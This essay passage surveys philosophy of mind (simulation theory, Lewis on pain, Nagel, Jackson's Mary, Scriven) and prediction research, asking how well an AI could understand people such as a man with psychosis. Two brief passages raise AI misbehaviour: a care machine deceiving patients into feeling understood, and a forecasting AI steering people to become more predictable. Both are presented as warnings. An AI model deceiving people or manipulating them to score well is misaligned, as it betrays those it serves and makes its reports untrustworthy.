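Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, shows that the simulation and theory accounts can be hard to distinguish. Suppose you could disconnect your heart, feed it pretend inputs and observe its response. You could then predict how someone else's heart would respond to three flights of stairs by running the test on your own and reading off the result, perhaps 120 beats a minute. If your heart had weaker muscle, a whole group of your predictions would change together, just as they would if you altered one statement in a theory of the heart. Heal argues that, on a standard definition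 of unspoken knowledge, you would then count as having a theory of hearts simply because you had a heart you could test. The same would apply to using your own mind to predict someone else's.

A machine could carry a spare mind in this sense, even if it worked nothing like us. Maia, a network that learned to play chess as people do, including their blunders, is a sort of spare chess player, and a much stronger program could consult it before advising a pupil. So simulation theory doesn't rule out a machine understanding people if it has a good enough model of a person to experiment on. But Heal's example assumes that the spare heart is similar to the hearts it stands for, and that similarity is hard to establish for a mind. Centaur, for example, predicted people's choices well, but its short-term memory and reaction times were unlike theirs.

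### Thinking about what other people think about

On Heal's view, to work out what a banker will conclude from a jump in inflation, you have to think about inflation yourself. This claim is narrower than "we use our minds as models", and she thinks it marks a more important disagreement with theory-theorists. They treat thoughts as separate from their objects, so knowing about bank rates would help you no more in dealing with someone's thoughts about bank rates than in dealing with babies.

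Heal grants that people also know some general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she doubts that anybody has a theory specific enough to predict what a person with a particular set of beliefs will conclude from them. Too much depends on background knowledge and on noticing when a usual rule doesn't apply. *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation* (Heal 2009) separates this claim, about how one ability depends on another, from the empirical hypothesis that the mind runs its ordinary machinery on pretend inputs.

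On this view, an outsider needs less than simulation theory first seemed to require. The interpreter has to be able to think about the same things as the person, but it does not have to be made of the same material or to have grown up in the same way. A language model that can reason about inflation would have much of what it needs to follow a banker's reasoning about it.

If you simulate somebody's reasoning by thinking through their beliefs to the sensible conclusion, you will be wrong whenever they reasoned badly. Heal accepts this, and claims simulation only for cases where the outcome is "rationally or intelligibly linked" to the thoughts it starts from. She uses this limit to explain some well-known failures of prediction. People value a mug more once they own it. They ask a higher price for a lottery ticket if they had a choice of tickets. Many people who are told they are good at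 telling real suicide notes from fakes go on believing it after learning that the evidence was made up. Other people fail to foresee all three effects. Heal's explanation is that the behaviour is irrational, so thinking through the person's beliefs doesn't predict it.

Stich and Nichols reply that Heal's notion of rationality can be adjusted to fit the results. In their example, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after both their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was late and left five minutes ago. 96% of people asked say Mr Tees is more upset, and they are probably right. But he has no better reason to be upset than Mr Crane, since neither could have done anything about the delay. If his reaction is rational enough to simulate, it is hard to see why fondness for one's own mug isn't. Heal allows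 for short cuts and hasty analogies, but gives no way of telling in advance which lapses are too irrational to simulate.

The objection succeeds against Heal's explanation, but not against her observation that imagination has blind spots. Stich and Nichols agree, and propose keeping that part of her theory while dropping the word "rational". Some of the processes that produce beliefs and decisions will run on pretend inputs and others won't, and only experiments can show which.

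People value a mug more once they own it, but hardly anyone learns of this endowment effect by imagining that they own one. Psychologists had to discover it through research and tell the rest of us. This is mildly encouraging for an interpreter without human-like cognition, because where human imagination fails, a machine that has read the research may be no worse off than we are.

*Simulation and irrationality* (2005) treats the gap as a point in Heal's favour. It argues that we understand deeply irrational people differently from the people we deal with every day, and that a good theory should preserve this difference, which theory-theory doesn't. Jaspers held a similar view. Once the man with the curtains believes that his neighbours are signalling, anyone can think along with him. But to understand how he came to take a twitch of the curtains as a message, any interpreter has to fall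 back on what it knows about causes.

### The madman and the Martian

An interpreter also needs a way to tell which mental states a strange being is in. Lewis's "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) is about what would make it true that such a being is in pain.

Lewis imagined a madman who feels pain as we do, and whose body is in the same state as ours when we feel it, but whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis also imagined a Martian whose pain has the usual causes and effects but a different physical basis. The Martian groans and pulls away when you pinch him, but he has nothing like our nerves. When he is in pain, small cavities in his feet inflate.

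Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that two simple theories of pain each get one of these cases wrong. If pain is a particular physical state, such as the firing of certain nerve fibres, the Martian is never in pain. If pain is whatever state is caused by injury and leads to groans and avoidance, the madman is never in pain.

Lewis combined the two theories by defining pain, for a given population, as the state that usually plays the role of pain among its members. For humans that state is the firing of those fibres, and for Martians it is the inflated feet. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that counts as pain for the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because his fibres are firing, and that state plays the role of pain in most humans.

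The answer then depends on which population is appropriate. Lewis gave four considerations for choosing one: it should be ours, the individual should belong to it, he should be typical of it, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. Alward gives these roughly equal weight and counts how many each candidate population satisfies. The last row gives the same count for a robot, a case Alward also raises.

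| Individual | Human beings | Martians | Only those like him | Appropriate population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madman | 3 (ours, member, natural kind) | 1 (natural kind) | 2 (member, typical) | Human beings |
| Martian | 2 (ours, natural kind) | 3 (member, typical, natural kind) | – | Martians |
| Mad Martian | 2 (ours, natural kind) | 2 (member, natural kind) | 2 (member, typical) | Tie |
| Robot | 2 (ours, natural kind) | 1 (natural kind) | 2 (member, typical) | Tie |

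Lewis wanted to say that a mad Martian, whose feet inflate for the wrong reasons, is also in pain, but his theory doesn't settle whether it is. Giving more weight to membership and natural kinds solves this problem, but not the problem of the robot, for whom being typical has to count for more than being human. Alward shows that other cases require the reverse, and concludes that the theory may be beyond repair.

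Other critics object to making one creature's pain depend on others at all. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, imagines a man in a state that works as pain in most people but as hunger in him. On Lewis's theory, he is in pain. If he killed everyone except the few who are like him, he would become typical, and his pain would turn into hunger without any change in his body. One reader suggested that an extinct population could still set the standard. Schwitzgebel answered that it would be just as odd for the man's pain to depend on distant history. He thinks every materialist option has some bizarre consequence, such as denying that madmen or Martians feel pain.

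In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott identifies a problem with the word "usually". If a tall man from Los Angeles swapped places with a man in New York two feet shorter, the average height in Los Angeles would change by about 150 nanometres. Likewise, what is typical of human beings barely depends on any one person. We could therefore match mental states to physical ones in the standard way for everyone else and in a perverse way for one man, and still fit the population just as well. Taken literally, the theory would let us ascribe almost any coherent set of beliefs and feelings to anyone. Elliott regards this as a detail for functionalists to fix rather than a reason to abandon the theory.

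The practical lesson survives these objections. Lewis (1983) drew it in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, where he revised his own earlier work. He had asked how to work out a man's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about that man alone, and he came to think this was the wrong question unless the man was one of a kind. An interpreter who studied only the madman would see someone who snaps his fingers and does mathematics, and would have to know about other human beings to suspect that he was in pain.

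Lewis was equally firm that pain is a feeling, and that his account hadn't left this out. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis, 1983), he considers someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread. He thinks this person lacks abilities rather than information, such as recognising the taste, imagining it, and predicting by imagination whether they would want more Vegemite ice cream. He compares them to a device that stores facts and also makes templates of the patterns someone shows it. The device may store a full description of a pattern it hasn't been shown and still be unable to recognise it. If Lewis is right, a machine that had read everything about fear but never been afraid would lack certain skills, but it might be able to get the same answers by other means.

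### Lions, octopuses and language models

People face the same problem when they try to understand an alien mind. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this, he describes arriving in a country with entirely strange traditions. You might master the language and still not understand the people, and not because you couldn't hear what they were saying to themselves. A common reading is that words get their meaning from the activities they belong to, and we share too few of these with lions.

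The claim that we couldn't understand a talking lion seems too strong if it covers everything the lion might say. Lions and people both eat, sleep, get hurt and look after their young. If a lion said that the third zebra was limping, we would know what it was talking about and could guess why it was interested. Heal's account suggests that our understanding would fail wherever the lion talked about something we ourselves couldn't think about.

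Octopuses differ from us more than lions do. Our last common ancestor with them lived more than half a billion years ago and was probably a small, worm-like animal. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which can act partly on their own. In *Other Minds* (2016), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith writes that meeting an octopus is likely the closest we will come to meeting an intelligent alien. Researchers have still made progress on octopus pain by looking for a state that plays the role of pain, much as Lewis did with his Martian. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook reported that octopuses avoided a chamber where they had been injected with acid, and came to prefer one where a local anaesthetic had relieved the acid's effects. This is reasonable evidence that something in the animal plays the role of pain, though it reveals little about what it is like to have eight partly independent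 arms.

A language model has our words but no way of life, unlike a lion, which shares much of our way of life but has no words. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist who has written about AI systems as exotic minds, suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. We can then describe the character in ordinary psychological words while remembering that the system producing it is very unlike a person.

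This advice matters because we are quick to simulate. When a chatbot writes that it is frightened, a reader imagines writing those words and assumes the chatbot has the fear that would go with them. But words are a small part of what fear produces in people, who also sweat, freeze and run away. A chatbot isn't obviously like Lewis's Martian, whose states play the same full causal role as ours in a different material, and the shopping experiments showed that models can make familiar choices by unfamiliar means. Lewis's appeal to the creature's own kind doesn't help much either, since nobody knows whether a model's kind is its copies, all language models, or the people whose writing it learned from.

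### Ants and their helpers

The gap might also be one of ability. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. It would probably have options no human has ever thought of, and our concepts might fit them badly. Nobody can give an example of an option that people can't conceive of, so Conitzer uses an analogy. He imagines the memoirs of humans who serve ants by doing what the ants want, as the ants would understand it.

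In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They never study disease, because ants have no such concept. When an infection comes, the colonies collapse. In the second, the humans have more freedom and a strong desire to kill anteaters near ants. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies for the satisfaction of spearing them. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

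Tighter rules have a drawback too, because they limit how humans can help. Some of the later humans are allowed only to pass on information, and there is no way to tell an ant about a fungus. Others are allowed only actions that ants would recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal.

In the last memoir, which is the most relevant to understanding, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they could comprehend what humans comprehend. It has decided, amid some controversy, that the ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council has any fact to discover, because ants who could grasp the question would no longer be the ants it was asked about. If he is right, humans could know everything about ants and still have to decide for themselves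 what was good for the ants.

People may be better able to understand a superintelligence than ants are to understand people. Conitzer considers the possibility that, with enough effort and some help from AI, people could follow what a superintelligence had in mind well enough to have a useful say. He sees no reason to be confident of this, and mentions that a century of quantum physics hasn't given anybody a comfortable intuitive grasp of it. But people, unlike ants, can ask questions and object to the answers.

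A family faces a small version of the council's question when it asks what the man with the curtains would want if he weren't ill. The family has much more evidence than the council, because he has been well before, people who knew him then can describe what he cared about, and if he recovers he can tell them whether they were right.

### When both minds are human

Differences between people also offer a way to test some of these ideas. Autism is neither madness nor irrationality, but psychologists long described it as a difficulty in understanding other minds. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that the difficulty goes both ways, and called this the double empathy problem. In his view, non-autistic people are often just as bad at understanding autistic people, but nobody calls this a deficit because they are the majority. He also thought that autistic people often understand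 the majority better than the majority understands them, because they have to live among it.

Some experiments support him. In a 2016 study, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed people's reactions to small events, such as hearing a joke or a compliment, and asked non-autistic viewers to work out what had happened. The viewers generally found this harder when the person on film was autistic.

In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues arranged 72 adults in chains of eight and had each person pass a story on to the next. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while chains that alternated between the two lost more of it. This looked like strong support for Milton, since it suggested that the mismatch caused the loss, not autism. But there were only three chains of each kind. In the team's repeat of the experiment with 311 people, published in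 2025, mixed chains passed on information as well as the others did.

The larger study should carry more weight. It still counts against the idea that autistic people are poor at passing on information, but it doesn't show that a mismatch between minds makes communication worse. The result doesn't refute Milton's main claim, because that claim was about whether people grasp each other's point of view, which is harder to measure than whether they pass on the details of a story.

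Simulation theory predicts that each side will have trouble understanding the other, because each uses its own mind as a model for one that works differently. Theory-theory can explain the same trouble, since most people have learned about minds from people like themselves. But it also explains why the side with more practice should do better, and this may also apply to AI. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, while most people have had only a few years' experience with language models.

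### What an interpreter would need

These arguments support four requirements for understanding a mind unlike one's own, though not all with the same force.

An interpreter needs to share the person's concepts, at least for whatever the person is thinking about. To understand the man with the curtains, an interpreter must grasp what a signal is, what neighbours are and why being watched is unpleasant. Heal's argument supports this requirement most directly, and Conitzer's ants show what happens when it isn't met. Language models can already discuss nearly any subject people discuss, so they plausibly meet it with us better than we would with a superintelligence.

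Understanding a mind built differently from one's own also takes causal knowledge, for cases where thinking along with somebody doesn't work. These include the mug that people overvalue, the step from the twitch to the message, and Lewis's madman. Much of this knowledge is about other members of the person's kind, since the individual's behaviour alone may be misleading. Theory-theory implies that an outsider can learn it, and simulation theory doesn't rule that out.

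A third requirement is to correct for self-projection. Stich and Nichols describe a predictor who is furious because she believes somebody has erased her computer files. If she tries to imagine a calm person's decision while angry, she may get it wrong. All interpreters have some bias of this kind, and an AI's could be a habit of expecting people to calculate. To correct for it, the interpreter must know how it differs from the person. This may be easier for a human psychiatrist than for an AI that has read thousands of descriptions of people but few reliable ones of itself.

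The last requirement is feedback from the people the interpreter is trying to understand. Support for this comes less from theories of mind than from cases where feedback is missing. The council can't ask the ants, and for decades researchers studied how well autistic people understand others without testing how well others understand autistic people. Feedback can be wrong, since someone in a psychosis may reject a correct account of it, and a person may accept a flattering account that is false. But it is the only one of the four requirements that can reveal a mistake the interpreter had no reason to suspect. An AI could ask the man what the half-drawn curtains mean before deciding for itself, and ask him again after he recovers.

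## Can a machine's understanding of human minds be complete?

Suppose an AI shared the curtain man's concepts, knew what causes psychosis, corrected for its own habits and asked him questions. It would understand him fairly well, but some people think it would always miss something. Some of their arguments are about empathic understanding and concern what experiences are like, and others are about prediction and concern people who react to forecasts. Researchers have also measured failures of prediction, which might come from poor data, weak methods or chance.

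### The bat and the colour scientist

In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. He held that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. Bats find their way by echolocation, a sense we lack. The Ethics Centre's *Ethics explainer what is it like to be a bat* explains his point that we can imagine having webbed arms, seeing poorly and hanging upside down all day, but this tells us only what it would be like for us to behave as a bat does.

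Nagel accepted that science can tell us a lot about bats. But he thought that objective knowledge is available from any point of view, while an experience is tied to one. He also thought that we can adopt another creature's point of view more easily the more it resembles us. If so, a psychiatrist who imagines seeing a message in a curtain may learn only what that would be like for a psychiatrist. Someone who has been through psychosis might get closer to the patient's experience, and a machine that has never been afraid would start much further away.

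Frank Jackson made a related argument in 1982 with a story about Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns every physical fact about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and screens. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. But she already knew all the physical facts, so Jackson concluded that physical science leaves some facts out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* states the idea more generally: someone could know everything physical about another conscious being and still not know how that being's experiences feel.

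The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists nine controversial assumptions behind the argument. The two most relevant here are that Mary gains information rather than an ability and that this information is new.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that Mary gains abilities rather than information. Lewis said the same of tasting Vegemite for the first time. Mary could know every fact about cycling and still be unable to ride a bicycle, and nobody would conclude that cycling involves non-physical facts. One objection is that someone can have the knowledge without the abilities. A woman with no visual imagination surely knows what red looks like while she is looking at a tomato, even if she can't picture the colour a minute later.

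Other philosophers accept that Mary gains knowledge, but think she comes to know an old fact under a new concept. *Knowledge Argument* (2011) explains this with Lois Lane, who knows that Superman can fly and only later learns that Clark Kent can. These are the same fact, since Superman and Clark are the same man. Likewise, Mary always knew the fact about red in scientific terms and now knows it through experience. The article then objects that Lois does learn new facts when she finds out who Clark is, such as that the quiet reporter she works with is the man who can fly. If Mary's case is similar, her new concept may bring new facts with it. Defenders reply that a concept we get from having an experience picks out the experience directly, without describing it, so it brings no further fact.

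### A machine that knows everything about psychosis

Suppose a machine is in Mary's position. It knows what happens in the curtain man's brain from moment to moment and has read everything patients have written about their delusions. Suppose also that it has no experiences, though nobody knows how to establish this for a real machine. What it lacks depends on which account of Mary is right.

| Account | What Mary gains when she sees red | What the machine lacks |
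|---|---|---|
| Jackson's argument | A fact that science left out | A fact about psychosis |
| Ability reply | Skills such as recognising and imagining red | Skills such as imagining the uncanny feeling |
| New concept for an old fact | Another way to think about a fact she knew | A way to think about psychosis, but no fact |

All three accounts leave some gap in the machine's empathic understanding. Unlike Mary, who can leave her room and see color for herself, this machine has no way to get the experience it lacks.

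The gap is narrower than it looks, though, because the Mary and bat thought experiments concern what a single experience is like, while much of empathic understanding is following how one thought leads to the next. A machine may be able to do that without having the experiences, just as a reader who has never heard voices can follow why the woman who heard them searched her light fittings. Like Jaspers's limit, the argument also applies to most psychiatrists, since they haven't had a psychotic episode.

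The argument also does not show that the machine's explanations must be incomplete. When Jackson first told Mary's story, he thought that the extra features of experience had no physical effects. If so, a complete account of what makes the man keep his blinds down could leave those features out. Jackson's claim that they had no effects was also one of the oddest parts of his view, because it implied that what red looks like plays no part in causing Mary to exclaim when she sees it. He later gave up his conclusion and accepted that the physical facts are all the facts.

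### Does care require real feeling?

Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue that AI cannot in principle have the empathy that health care requires. They think simulating empathy with AI is impossible because AI can't experience emotion, and immoral because patients in distress deserve empathy from a human being (San Francisco State University, *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy*, 2021). Perry (2023) takes the same side in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*.

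One answer is that a patient may benefit from the expression of empathy, whatever lies behind it. *In praise of empathic AI* cites a study of medical questions on a Reddit forum, in which health professionals rated ChatGPT's replies above those of verified doctors for both quality and bedside manner. But the judges were not the people who had asked the questions. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* blames the result on health systems that leave doctors too little time and too much paperwork. It calls for research on patient outcomes, including missed diagnoses, instead of on how empathic a reply sounds.

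A second answer is that what an AI needs depends on its job. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) contrasts an AI care assistant, which has to aid the patient, with mental health therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness. In the latter two, feeling cared for is associated with better health, and many people believe it is essential. The article reports arguments that patients must perceive that the carer understands and respects their experience, and wants to help because their wellbeing matters in itself.

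This condition is about what the patient perceives, so a machine without feelings could meet it by deceiving the patient. That might work until the patient found out. It would also be a bad idea with the curtain man, who could easily come to see the chatbot as his one true ally. The impossibility claim therefore seems strongest for honest long-term care, and even there it rests on the premise that AI can't experience emotion, which nobody has shown. The moral claim doesn't need that premise, because someone could think that a frightened person deserves human company even if machines had feelings. But that claim is about what we owe patients, and it gives no reason to think that a machine must misunderstand them.

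### People who set out to defy a forecast

Predictive understanding faces a problem unrelated to inner feelings. People may find out what someone has predicted and do something else. Suppose the curtain man becomes convinced that his neighbours are predicting his movements. He can leave by the front door or the back, and he cares more about proving them wrong than about which door he uses.

He could toss a coin, and the neighbours would be right half the time. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that he can do better. If he knows everything the neighbours know about him and has time to do the same calculation, he can work out their forecast and use the other door. Suppose their information correctly implied that he would use the front door. He would realise this and use the back door, making the implication false. Their information must therefore imply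 either a wrong forecast or none at all.

Keeping the forecast secret wouldn't help, because he can work it out for himself. In Scriven's words, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." The forecasters also can't outwit him by predicting one door and then switching to the other, because he will duplicate their final forecast.

The argument limits prediction but not explanation. Scriven accepted that something causes the man to choose a door, and that we could find out afterwards what it was.

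David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), pointing out a hidden premise that the forecaster and the man can both finish calculating. To forecast his choice, she has to work through his reasoning, which includes his attempt to work through hers. The more calculation either one does, the more the other needs. Suppose, for simplicity, that each can finish only with more computing time than the other has. Then they can't both finish. If she has ten hours and he has eight, she finishes and he doesn't, so he has no forecast to defy. If he has twelve, she can't finish and has to guess.

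It may then be true that every forecaster could meet someone she can't predict, and also that every person could meet a forecaster who can predict them. It doesn't follow that there could be a person whom nobody can predict, which is what Scriven wanted to show. Giving the man unlimited time doesn't fix the argument, because the forecaster could have unlimited time too, and unless both can finish, they would go on calculating for ever.

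Lewis and Richardson reject the hidden premise but don't prove it false. They say they can find no reason to accept it, and they treat Scriven's conclusion, which follows from it, as a good reason to reject it. That won't persuade anyone who finds his conclusion believable, but Scriven's proof needs the premise, and he gave no argument for it. If they are right, whoever can calculate more has the advantage. An AI would usually beat an unaided person, though perhaps not a person with an AI of their own.

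### Announcing a forecast to a crowd

If the forecaster tells the man her prediction, he no longer has to calculate anything. Forecasts about the economy, elections and traffic are often public. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made accurate economic forecasting impossible. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954 by asking whether a forecast can change what people do and still come true.

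Suppose a forecaster announces that a share *p* of a town's residents will drive to the beach on Saturday. People dislike crowds, so the higher the forecast, the fewer of them go:

share who go = 0.8 − 0.6*p*

| Announced share | Share who go |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

Most announcements make themselves false, but an announcement of 0.5 comes true. The forecaster finds it by setting the announced number equal to its own result, *p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, which gives 1.6*p* = 0.8 and so *p* = 0.5. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point.

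The argument doesn't depend on this particular formula. The true share can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. If the share changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, at least one forecast must equal the share that results.

A single person who always does the opposite of the forecast doesn't respond smoothly. If the forecaster says he will go to the beach, he stays at home, and if she says he will stay, he goes, so she has no true forecast to announce. A crowd can contain many people like him and still have a fixed point, because they may react at different forecast levels. One person stays at home when the forecast reaches 0.3 and another only when it reaches 0.6, so the total changes gradually as the forecast rises.

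An unannounced prediction avoids the problem because it can't affect what it predicts. If the forecaster seals her number in an envelope, the same share of people will go as would have gone without her prediction. Nor does the prediction affect the contrary man, provided he can't work it out. But a forecaster who acts on a prediction may reveal it. Scriven describes an insurance agent who turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, and may start driving more carefully.

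A true announcement may exist without anybody being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster would have to know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe her. In the beach example, she could find the true announcement by trial and error. If she announces 0.8 in the first week and the previous week's result every week after that, her forecasts go 0.8, 0.32, 0.61, 0.44, 0.54 and so on, approaching 0.5. This works because each error is only 0.6 times as large as the one before. If people overreacted, her errors could grow instead. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

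Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who chooses among announcements at random can always be right on average, or nearly so, even when no single announcement would come true. Suppose the contrary man goes to the beach when she puts the chance at 50% or less, and stays at home when she puts it higher. On a random half of the days she announces exactly 50%, and on the rest slightly more. He then goes on half the days, so her forecasts are almost exactly right on average. But taken at face value, they are no use for predicting what he will do on a particular day. Anyone who looked at the two announcements separately would see that he goes every time she says 50% and never when she says slightly more.

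Perdomo gives a more worrying example, in which an event is always one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. Forecasts near 50% are right on average, but their mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is about 0.25. If the forecaster announces 0% instead, the event happens only 1% of the time and the error drops to 0.01. The forecaster becomes more accurate by changing what happens, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. If developers reward an AI for accurate public forecasts, it could have the same reason to make people more predictable.

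### How well can models forecast illness and lives?

In practice, predictions often fail for reasons unrelated to defiance. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tried to predict which people with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks in a drug trial. They had 217 pieces of information, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, on each of 1,513 patients from five international trials. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

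| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients the model learned from | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

A score of 0.54 is too low to guide a doctor's choice of treatment. In these trials, roughly 34 of every 100 patients went into remission. If the model is right about 54% of the patients who will go into remission and 54% of those who won't, it will correctly predict remission for about 18 of the 34 and wrongly predict it for about 30 of the other 66. About 38% of the patients it picks will then go into remission, compared with 34% of all patients.

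Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure. Patients with the same diagnosis may differ too much between trials, though the models did hardly any better when the trials were most similar. The trials may not have collected the right data, since they recorded little about patients' social circumstances. And outcomes may depend on the setting, such as how a trial recruits and treats people. A model can't learn the effect of the setting from one trial, because the setting is the same for everyone in it. The models were simple by current standards, so these results don't show that newer ones would fail too. But more flexible models that can detect complicated interactions showed the same pattern.

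Predicting the lives of people who aren't patients is also hard. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction, for half of the families, and had to predict them for the rest. The researchers scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predicting the average for everybody. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a model that used four facts about each family.

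Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used data from the same families to test whether those six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as a teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But the median gain over a model that used a single fact was only 0.01. The researchers used standard methods and didn't test newer ones, including models already trained on many kinds of tables.

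A Dutch competition did include newer methods. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, had 147 researchers predict who would have a child within three years. Some used a survey, and a smaller group also used government records covering about six million people. Models were scored from 0 to 1 on F1, which combines the share of actual parents that a model finds with the share of its predicted parents who have a child. The best scores were 0.76 on the survey and 0.59 on the records. A language model and another advanced model trained on people's life histories both scored 0.57 on the records, slightly below a well-established method.

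The two best scores aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. But when the researchers tested both models on the same people, the records still gave no advantage. A model that used only people's survey answers about whether they intended to have children scored 0.64.

### Missing data or chance?

A low score doesn't show why prediction failed. Sivak and colleagues tried to find out how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated people whose births depended only on their age, whether they had a partner, whether they wanted a child, and luck. Luck determined which month a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy led to a birth, and whether contraception failed. They then trained a model on everything about these simulated people except the luck. It scored 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception,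 and 0.88 to 0.96 for the records.

The gap between 0.76 and that ceiling could come from missing information, weak methods or other kinds of chance. More data of the same sort probably won't close it, because adding people improved the survey model only slightly after about 1,000, and the records model only slightly after about 100,000. The gap between the ceiling and 1 comes from what the researchers define as chance, but even this isn't quite a limit in principle. They treated differences in fertility between people of the same age as luck, and a medical test might reveal some of them in advance.

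Nobody has calculated a similar ceiling for psychosis, so we can't tell whether a model that scores 0.54 in a new trial is near the ceiling or far below it.

Researchers had published more than 750 articles using the American family data, and presumably thought they had learned something about how children's lives unfold. Salganik and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile this with the poor predictions. We may understand much less than we think. Prediction may be the wrong test, because someone can understand what causes eviction without being able to say who will be evicted. Or our understanding may be correct but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why such events are hard to predict. The Dutch simulation is a small example of that kind of explanation. We know how conception happens, and from this we can see why nobody can predict the month.

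### How much is enough?

Even perfect prediction wouldn't settle what the man with the curtains wants, so accurate forecasting alone wouldn't make an AI safe for him. Many useful decisions also need much less than complete understanding. If he asks a chatbot when his neighbours usually leave for work, the chatbot doesn't have to predict what he will do. A small chance that he means to confront them is reason enough to ask why he wants to know, and asking does little harm if he is planning a surprise party.

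But calling the police or having him taken to hospital against his will would require a reliable forecast about him as an individual, because a mistake could do lasting harm and confirm his fears. Nothing in the clinical trials suggests that models can make such a forecast. An AI could still help by telling his doctor what he has said and how uncertain its forecast is.

A machine might never know what psychosis is like, and it is harder to say how much this matters. It seems to matter little for noticing danger, but more for someone who wants the company of a person who has been through psychosis. A chatbot without that experience could still truthfully tell them that it hasn't.

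An AI that doesn't know how incomplete its understanding is may be more dangerous than one that understands less. A hospital that tested a model only on patients from its training data would see a balanced accuracy of 0.72 and have no reason to expect 0.54 on new patients.
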